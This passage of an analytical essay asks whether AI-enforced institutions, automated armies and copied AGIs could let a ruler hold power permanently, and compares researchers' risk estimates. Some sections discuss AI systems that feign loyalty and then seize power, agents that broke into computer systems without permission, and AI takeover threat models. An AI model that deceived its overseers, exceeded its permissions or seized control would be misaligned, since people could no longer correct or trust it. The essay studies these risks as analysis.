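Removing the most common causes of collapse would not make a regime permanent. As a rough illustration, suppose Svolik's percentages applied to the 5 per cent yearly risk, even though he counted leaders and Geddes and colleagues counted regimes. Eliminating coups would reduce the risk to about 1.7 per cent a year and raise the chance of lasting 50 years from 8 to 43 per cent. If automation also eliminated uprisings and public pressure, the risk would fall to about 0.6 per cent a year. The regime would then have roughly a three in four chance of lasting 50 years, but only about a one in 400 chance of lasting 1,000. The calculation leaves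 out any new dangers automation created.

Permanent power therefore requires the risk of losing it to keep falling towards zero. MacAskill calls one way this might happen "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government is very likely to stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20. It then uses those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. At each stage, the ruler needs only a good chance of reaching the next one with better tools, not a plan for staying in power forever.

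For a government to have a chance of ruling permanently, its yearly risk of losing power also has to fall fast enough. Suppose the first stage of its rule lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every stage. Its average yearly risk roughly halves from one stage to the next, so it falls towards zero. The government has a 35 per cent chance of still being in power after ten stages, or just over 10,000 years, but that chance keeps shrinking by a tenth with each stage, so the government eventually loses power. If the chance of losing power in each stage also halves, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of ruling forever.

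Past rates of collapse can't settle whether power gained this way will become permanent. An observer might think a regime has a 10 per cent chance of facing no risk of collapse and a 90 per cent chance of facing a risk of 1 per cent a year. On those estimates, its chance of lasting a millennium is about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the regime is truly secure. Applying the average risk of 0.9 per cent to every year would wrongly give a chance of about one in 8,000. Over very long periods, survival depends almost entirely on whether lock-in is possible, and we can't learn that from dictators who lacked the technology.

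### The case for lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether luck might explain why totalitarian states fell quickly. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he calls succession the key to their longevity. A totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it also has to keep up with them, which means exposing its future leaders to the outside world, where they may lose that belief. He concludes that the worst political danger would be movement towards a world government, which would free the regime from this dilemma, and that the worst technological danger would be anything that solved the problem of succession.

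Tokugawa Japan fits his account quite well, although it was not totalitarian. The shoguns took power in 1603, restricted foreign trade and travel, and ruled for more than 250 years. Isolation had left Japan far behind in weapons by 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that the country open its ports. The regime fell 15 years later. Falling behind in weapons would not have endangered a regime without foreign rivals.

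Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He describes this as a guess on a difficult question. Even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years would require an annual risk of collapse below 0.07 per cent, about a seventieth of the postwar rate.

For some time, people suspected that AI could cause lock-in but had not fully worked out the argument. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", and said that no detailed technical report supported it. One of the few sources he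 could cite was a set of informal notes by Riedel.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then developed the argument at length in "AGI and Lock-in". They claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals and build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly much longer. Forethought's later essay summarises how a dominant power could do it:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution, which could be very complicated, and to have the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
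2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing James Madison and Alexander Hamilton back to explain what they meant by the US Constitution. Human institutions can't do this. Judges and officials die, their successors interpret the same words differently, and these small changes add up over generations.

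Copying is the strongest part of the argument, because engineers already understand it. Suppose the owner keeps five copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year, and repairs damaged copies from good ones every year. The chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A few more copies would make accidental loss less likely than almost any natural disaster. Copying protects the information, but it doesn't guarantee that the information describes what the ruler wanted or that anybody will obey it.

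The essay adds other ways to keep values in place. Rulers might live indefinitely, or leave digital copies of themselves in charge. They might design new people and AI systems to agree with them, and would then hardly need to watch their citizens. People might also alter their own minds so they could never lose a political or religious belief. All of these go far beyond present technology, but MacAskill suggests that rapid technological progress after AGI might make them possible.

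He also expects outside shocks to become rarer. New technology has often upset old regimes, but a civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would face few such surprises. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for disasters. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. The analogy shows that past upheaval doesn't rule out future stability, but it gives no reason to think that a particular ruler would be in power when stability arrived. That ruler would first have to survive all the upheavals that came before technology reached its limits.

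Caplan's account requires that no rivals remain, but MacAskill thinks lock-in might be possible even with several powers. Two states could agree on a treaty and build all their military AI to enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems closely enough to trust them. If defence became much easier than attack, states might also hold their territory indefinitely without any agreement. A dictator could then rule his own country permanently without conquering any others.

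Locked-in institutions would not have to be tyrannical. The US Constitution has kept some of its framers' values influential for more than two centuries, and AI-enforced institutions might preserve values for far longer. Such institutions might appeal to people who want to prevent a permanent dictatorship. But they would preserve a constitution's mistakes along with its values, and anyone who gained control before they were complete could choose different values.

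### Rulers may change their minds

The most obvious weakness in the case for permanence is that rulers can change. Chiang Ching-kuo inherited a dictatorship in Taiwan and ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. Pressure at home and abroad influenced him, but his security forces could have kept enforcing it. A ruler who lived for centuries would have far more time to become bored, remorseful or religious.

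MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might reflect on his values or give up power. He thinks a dictator is less likely to do so than an ordinary politician, because a dictator never has to hear opposing arguments. A ruler might also prevent his own preferences from changing, or hand enforcement to an AGI that would ignore him if he later changed his mind.

Permanence would require an unusual ruler, since most dictators prefer to keep their options open. If he can still change the rules, the regime depends on his character and on his control of whatever lets him change them. If he gives up that power, he can't correct a badly drafted rule that begins to hurt him. The first few years would probably reveal many such rules. A cautious ruler would therefore delay giving up that power, and each delay would give him and everyone else another chance to change course.

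### Insiders may compete

A group that seized power together would also have to decide whose goals the machines should serve. Its members might never agree, or might agree on a compromise that each planned to break. In the short run, the same AI that protected them all from the population could help any one of them against the others.

MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But copies share a ruler's goals only if those goals, like the triumph of communism, don't refer to the ruler himself. Copies who each want to be in charge are rivals. Stalin spent much of his career removing people who wanted his job, and his copies would know how to do the same. An AGI that simply enforced a fixed constitution would avoid this problem, but the ruler would have to trust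 it more than he trusted copies of himself.

### Identical systems share faults

The calculation with five copies assumed that they failed independently. If they all run the same software, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The large number of machines gave no protection because they had all received the same update.

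Suppose such a flaw would disable the enforcing AGI once in 10,000 years on average. The yearly risk is then 0.01 per cent however many copies the owner keeps, and the AGI has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the safeguards protecting society from AI may look separate but fail together if they depend on the same communications or institutions, so their number matters less than what they depend on.

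A regime could reduce this risk by using several different designs, which are less likely to share the same faults. But these systems may also interpret the constitution differently, and someone has to settle their disputes. Reloading the original AGI doesn't avoid this trade-off, because it would have the same blind spots as on the first day, and the world would have changed a great deal since then.

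### Distant settlements may split off

Settling space could give a regime more resources and protect it from disasters on Earth, but it would also make supervision much harder. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so an order sent from one side would take 100,000 years to reach the other. By then, the settlement receiving it might have changed completely.

More settlements also mean more chances for one to leave. If 1,000 settlements each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of breaking away in a given period, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent. MacAskill thinks the first owners of star systems might be able to keep them indefinitely if the systems are very easy to defend. In that case, the central regime also couldn't recover a system that broke away.

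Supporters of the lock-in argument can answer that the settlements would not need orders, because each would carry the same AGI, with the same goals and its own way to check for errors. None would then have a reason to leave. If the checks worked, a calculation that treats each settlement's chance of leaving as separate would no longer apply. If they failed, the settlements would be too far away for anyone to fix the problem in time.

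### The machines may not obey

A person could rule permanently only if he could control his machines, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee that control. During 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents had acted outside their instructions, including against computer systems they had no permission to enter. The agents were not trying to gain power over people, and future systems may be more reliable. But enforcing one goal for thousands of years would require a rate of disobedience far lower than developers can now achieve.

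A hidden fault would be worse than an obvious one, because a ruler would be unlikely to give an army to AI that openly ignored him. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups considers systems that only pretend to share the plotters' goals, and suggests that a coup using them might succeed for a while before the systems took power for themselves. Error-checking would not prevent this, because it compares later systems with the original and would preserve any wrong goal the original had.

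A dictator who lost control to his own machines would not have ruled for ever, but his subjects might be no freer. Many of the things that weaken a ruler's hold, such as new leaders, honest officials or a successful revolt, can return some power to the population, but a takeover by machines would not. The machines might keep control of the factories, weapons and surveillance systems he had built, and his death would not threaten that control.

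## How seriously do writers on catastrophic risk take the possibility?

Several researchers rank the use of AI to seize power among the most serious dangers people face, roughly equal to AI systems themselves taking over. Others expect people to lose their influence gradually, and sceptics doubt that AI will change armies and economies fast enough for anyone to seize that much power. Nearly all of them are judging concentration of power as a whole, and automated mines, factories and armies are only one route to it. Nobody seems to have published a probability for that route alone.

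### Those who rank it among the gravest risks

When Davidson presented Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, he called the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". He suggested that the best way to take over the world might be to stage a coup in the country leading in AI and expand from there. He sees the decisive step as replacing people who could refuse orders with machines that obey one person. A large robot industry would help a plotter but might not be necessary.

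MacAskill and Moorhouse give industry a larger role in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that a company at the frontier could then build an automated army from scratch very quickly. They list concentration of power as one of ten "grand challenges". A development qualifies if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference in value between painless extinction and the best possible civilisation. A 1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of that difference would be enough, so the threshold is fairly low, and inclusion on the list doesn't imply that the ten challenges are equally important.

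They also calculate that a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, and infer that somebody might build them quickly and in secret. They put the volume of a 4 by 4 by 2 centimetre box at 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32, so the ten billion drones they allow for would need about one and a quarter hangars. This correction hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the drones' volume doesn't show how long it would take to make ten billion motors, batteries and charges.

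MacAskill and Moorhouse want rival companies and states to agree to share power before anyone knows who will lead, because the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours also places the problem among the most pressing in the world, though it ranks AI takeover first. Its profile of the problem, Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, gives no probability but describes the chance as "high enough to be very concerning", though "far from guaranteed". Experts the charity consulted disagreed about whether coups, extreme wealth or control of information would matter most. In the profile's scenario, which involves no robot soldiers, executives steer a government council through AI advisers that run on their company's systems. By 2035 the executives could seize control outright but have no need to.

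The profile relies a good deal on the intuition that a handful of people should not decide everyone's future, and calls its more detailed arguments about harm "more brittle". It estimates that only a few dozen people are working on the risk. Yet it advises most readers to keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly, because publicity could give ambitious people ideas or prompt everyone to try to seize power first.

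These three judgements come from one small circle. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and works at Forethought with Moorhouse, Davidson and Hadshar, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes something close to a fully automated military in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, with AI steering each one and a more powerful AI coordinating them all. Such a force might be able to defeat any army in the world and follow every citizen. His main fear about these weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

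Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. He wants democracies to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China and to arm themselves with AI, but to ban its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies more valuable than the warnings.

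Amodei has a commercial interest in several of the essay's arguments. Chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, the armed forces of democracies are potential customers, and his list of threats puts companies like his own last. Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei admits that his position is awkward, and the promise he proposes on military hardware would also bind Anthropic. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which suggests that he meant at least part of what he wrote.

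Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "predominance" in AI. But the officials who controlled such a lead could use it at home, as Katzke and Futerman argued about winning the race. Amodei recognizes this risk and compares an armed democracy to an immune system that might attack the body. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive should oversee the weapons, but he doesn't explain how they would stop a leader who already commanded them.

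### Losing power without a usurper

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about a decline that nobody plans. One of them, David Duvenaud, drew historical comparisons in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. If Duvenaud is right, even the owner of an automated economy might gradually lose control of it to rivals or to the systems that manage it.

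The two fears overlap. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in another interview that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, because checks and balances that work at human speed might not restrain vast AI workforces. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the subject in a similar way, with autonomous weapons under deliberate misuse and the concentration of power under gradual, systemic risks. It counts a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as an existential risk, in the same class as extinction.

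A third group worries most about AI that escapes everyone's control. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* claims that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It argues that AI powerful enough to do this is possible, that competition will lead somebody to build it, that some of it will have the wrong goals because alignment is difficult and many developers will attempt it, and that seizing power would help achieve a wide range of wrong goals. On this view, a dictator with an automated army would probably soon lose power to the AI that runs it.

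### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

People who fear both human and AI takeover have to compare them, because a measure against one may make the other more likely. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note that Forethought labels rough, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking a human ruler would be worse. He argues that developers reward AI for being honest, patient and kind, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people. Developers can also monitor an AI system in training far more closely than society can monitor a person.

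But the humans and AI systems that actually seized power would probably be worse than average, and this could reverse the ranking. Suppose the quality of a ruler's values follows a bell curve. For humans the average is 50 and the standard deviation 10. For AI the average is 60 but the standard deviation is 30, because we know much less about what future systems will want. If only those who score below 30 seize power, the human usurpers average about 26 and the AI ones about 14. (The figures are invented, but Davidson makes the same point with a graph.)

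Davidson then argues that this overstates the case against AI. Whether a system takes over depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts correction. A takeover would show that developers had failed to teach it those things, but would be only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. People who want absolute power, by contrast, are unusually likely to be callous, vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals would have no comparable wish to hurt anyone. He also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes, unless the ruler took advice from AI.

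Much of this extrapolates from how current chatbots behave. Davidson concedes that future systems may do most of their training on automated tasks, where developers reward success and pay little attention to kindness. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, fit that concern better than his picture of well-behaved machines. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, recalled that several people had considered the question before and reached the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover would probably be better on average.

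If they are right, preventing a coup might even do harm, because a successful coup might end the race that makes AI takeover likely. A reader of Forethought's coup report supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. On those figures, if a coup would remove the risk of an AI takeover, preventing it loses more expected value than accepting it whenever that risk is above 10 per cent.

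A coup of this kind works only if the AI systems hand power to the person who gave the orders. A reply in Forethought's discussion pointed out that alignment must be going fairly well in a world where that happens. The chance of an AI takeover might then be only 3 per cent, which would make a coup the worse risk. The same reply accepted that people who consider AI takeover ten times as bad should check how each safeguard against coups affects the risk of takeover. Audits for hidden goals help against both dangers. Giving rival projects equally powerful AI would make a coup harder, but it could also intensify the race.

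### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by organisations that have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. Courts, regulators and competitors would therefore have time to respond before AI ran anything essential.

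In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argue that even very capable AI would have only the power people gave it, so they recommend limiting that power and making institutions more resilient. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because this would itself concentrate power. They worry about surveillance, inequality and democratic decline, but see these as the kinds of harm that earlier technologies have also caused.

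Their case is much stronger for industry than for armies. The essay explicitly excludes military AI, and a government that fears losing a war may accept machines that a hospital would reject. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that mines, foundries and repair shops will soon run without people, but a weaker reason to doubt that a ruler could acquire a few thousand loyal robots.

Other critics think that power is already becoming concentrated. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that a few firms are using AI to extend their control over the economy, and that talk of future superintelligence helps them avoid scrutiny. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expect people to become dependent on the companies that own robots, and mention a coup only as a possible later result. They recommend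 safety tests, certification and clear liability rules, which would do more to protect ordinary customers than to stop someone from seizing power.

A recent case supports the view that companies already hold unusual power. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. That was probably prudent, but it meant that a private company decided who could use the model to defend themselves.

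80,000 Hours notes, among the objections to its own view, that distrust of AI could also protect people. Someone plotting a coup would hesitate to use machines that they suspected might turn on them.

### The case for some centralisation

Some concentration of power might prevent other disasters. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used one. He concludes that surviving such a discovery might require policing that could stop almost any individual from causing mass destruction, and a global authority that could stop states from doing so. He doesn't claim to know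 that the urn contains a black ball, and he acknowledges that the surveillance needed for such policing could help a despot.

80,000 Hours sets out a similar case for AI. A developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. A single dominant country would have no other great power to fight. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives a further reason, since two of its steps depend on competition or on there being many developers.

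The main objection to a single project is that a usurper could gain power by capturing it. Someone who wanted to seize a divided industry and several armies would have to defeat or win over many people, whereas someone who captured the project would only need to change whose orders the machines followed. Whether centralisation is worthwhile depends on how likely capture is. To use invented figures, if each of 20 independent AI projects has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A single project would carry its own 1 per cent risk plus the risk of capture. If capture would be equally catastrophic, centralisation is safer only if the chance of capture is below about 17 per cent.

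The calculation leaves out the struggle to become the single project, which could lead states and companies to take greater risks. It also assumes that the project's AI obeys somebody. If it did not, centralisation would have given the AI control of both the factories and the army. 80,000 Hours thinks the net effect on other AI risks is unclear, and notes that domestic regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards might reduce those risks without putting anyone in sole charge.

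### The judgements side by side

| Writer | Whom or what they fear | Decisive step | How bad | How likely | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Heads of AI projects, heads of state, military officials | AI that obeys one person replaces people who could refuse | Comparable in importance to AI takeover | Davidson: about 10% in 30 years, by all routes | Law-following AI, audits, shared control |
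| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Whoever controls superintelligence | Very rapid progress in technology and industry | One of ten grand challenges | No figure | Spread chips, data centres and access across democracies |
| 80,000 Hours | A handful of people in companies or governments | Coups, wealth and control of information reinforce one another | Among the most pressing problems, below AI takeover | "Far from guaranteed" | Transparency, audits, wider access |
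| Amodei | China's rulers first, AI companies last | One side gains a runaway lead in AI | Possible global totalitarian dictatorship | No figure | Chip controls, armed democracies, limits at home |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | States and firms replace people to stay competitive | Permanent loss of human influence | No figure | Keep people's influence over institutions |
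| *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* | Misaligned AI | Competing developers build AI they can't control | Permanent disempowerment or extinction | Expects it by 2100 | Not directed at human usurpers |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ordinary misuse and inequality | Organisations give AI too much power | Serious, but like earlier technologies | Expect slow change | Resilient institutions |
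| AI Now Institute | Large technology companies | Firms control data, computing and markets | Serious harm already | Already under way | Curb corporate power |
| Bostrom | Individuals and states with devastating technology | Discovery of a "black ball" | Destruction of civilisation | Uncertain | Stronger policing and global governance |

### What the probabilities cover

Davidson gives the most direct estimate. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years at about 10 per cent, and the chance of a coup without AI at perhaps 2 per cent. He expects most of the danger to arise once AI has become extremely powerful. His 10 per cent figure covers every route to an AI-enabled coup, including many that would not need private factories.

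In October 2025, the *AI 2027* researchers, whose scenario describes in detail how AI might develop, published guesses about whether the head of an AI company would use AI to become a dictator. They put the chance at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over first. Someone who accepted 10 per cent and thought AI had an even chance of taking over first would put the overall chance at 5 per cent. The guesses leave out presidents and generals and would be higher if they included groups of conspirators.

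In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than half thought that the use of AI by authoritarian rulers to control populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Their answers show how much attention they think the problem should get, not how likely they think it is, and rulers could control a population with cameras and software alone, without autonomous factories or weapons. The survey's better-known figures on extinction and disempowerment are about people being unable to control AI, so they don't estimate the chance that one person takes power by controlling it.

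Turning any of these numbers into an estimate for integrated production and military capacity requires knowing what share of takeovers would depend on that capacity, and no published work gives that share. If the share were a fifth, to pick an arbitrary number, Davidson's 10 per cent for coups would become 2 per cent.
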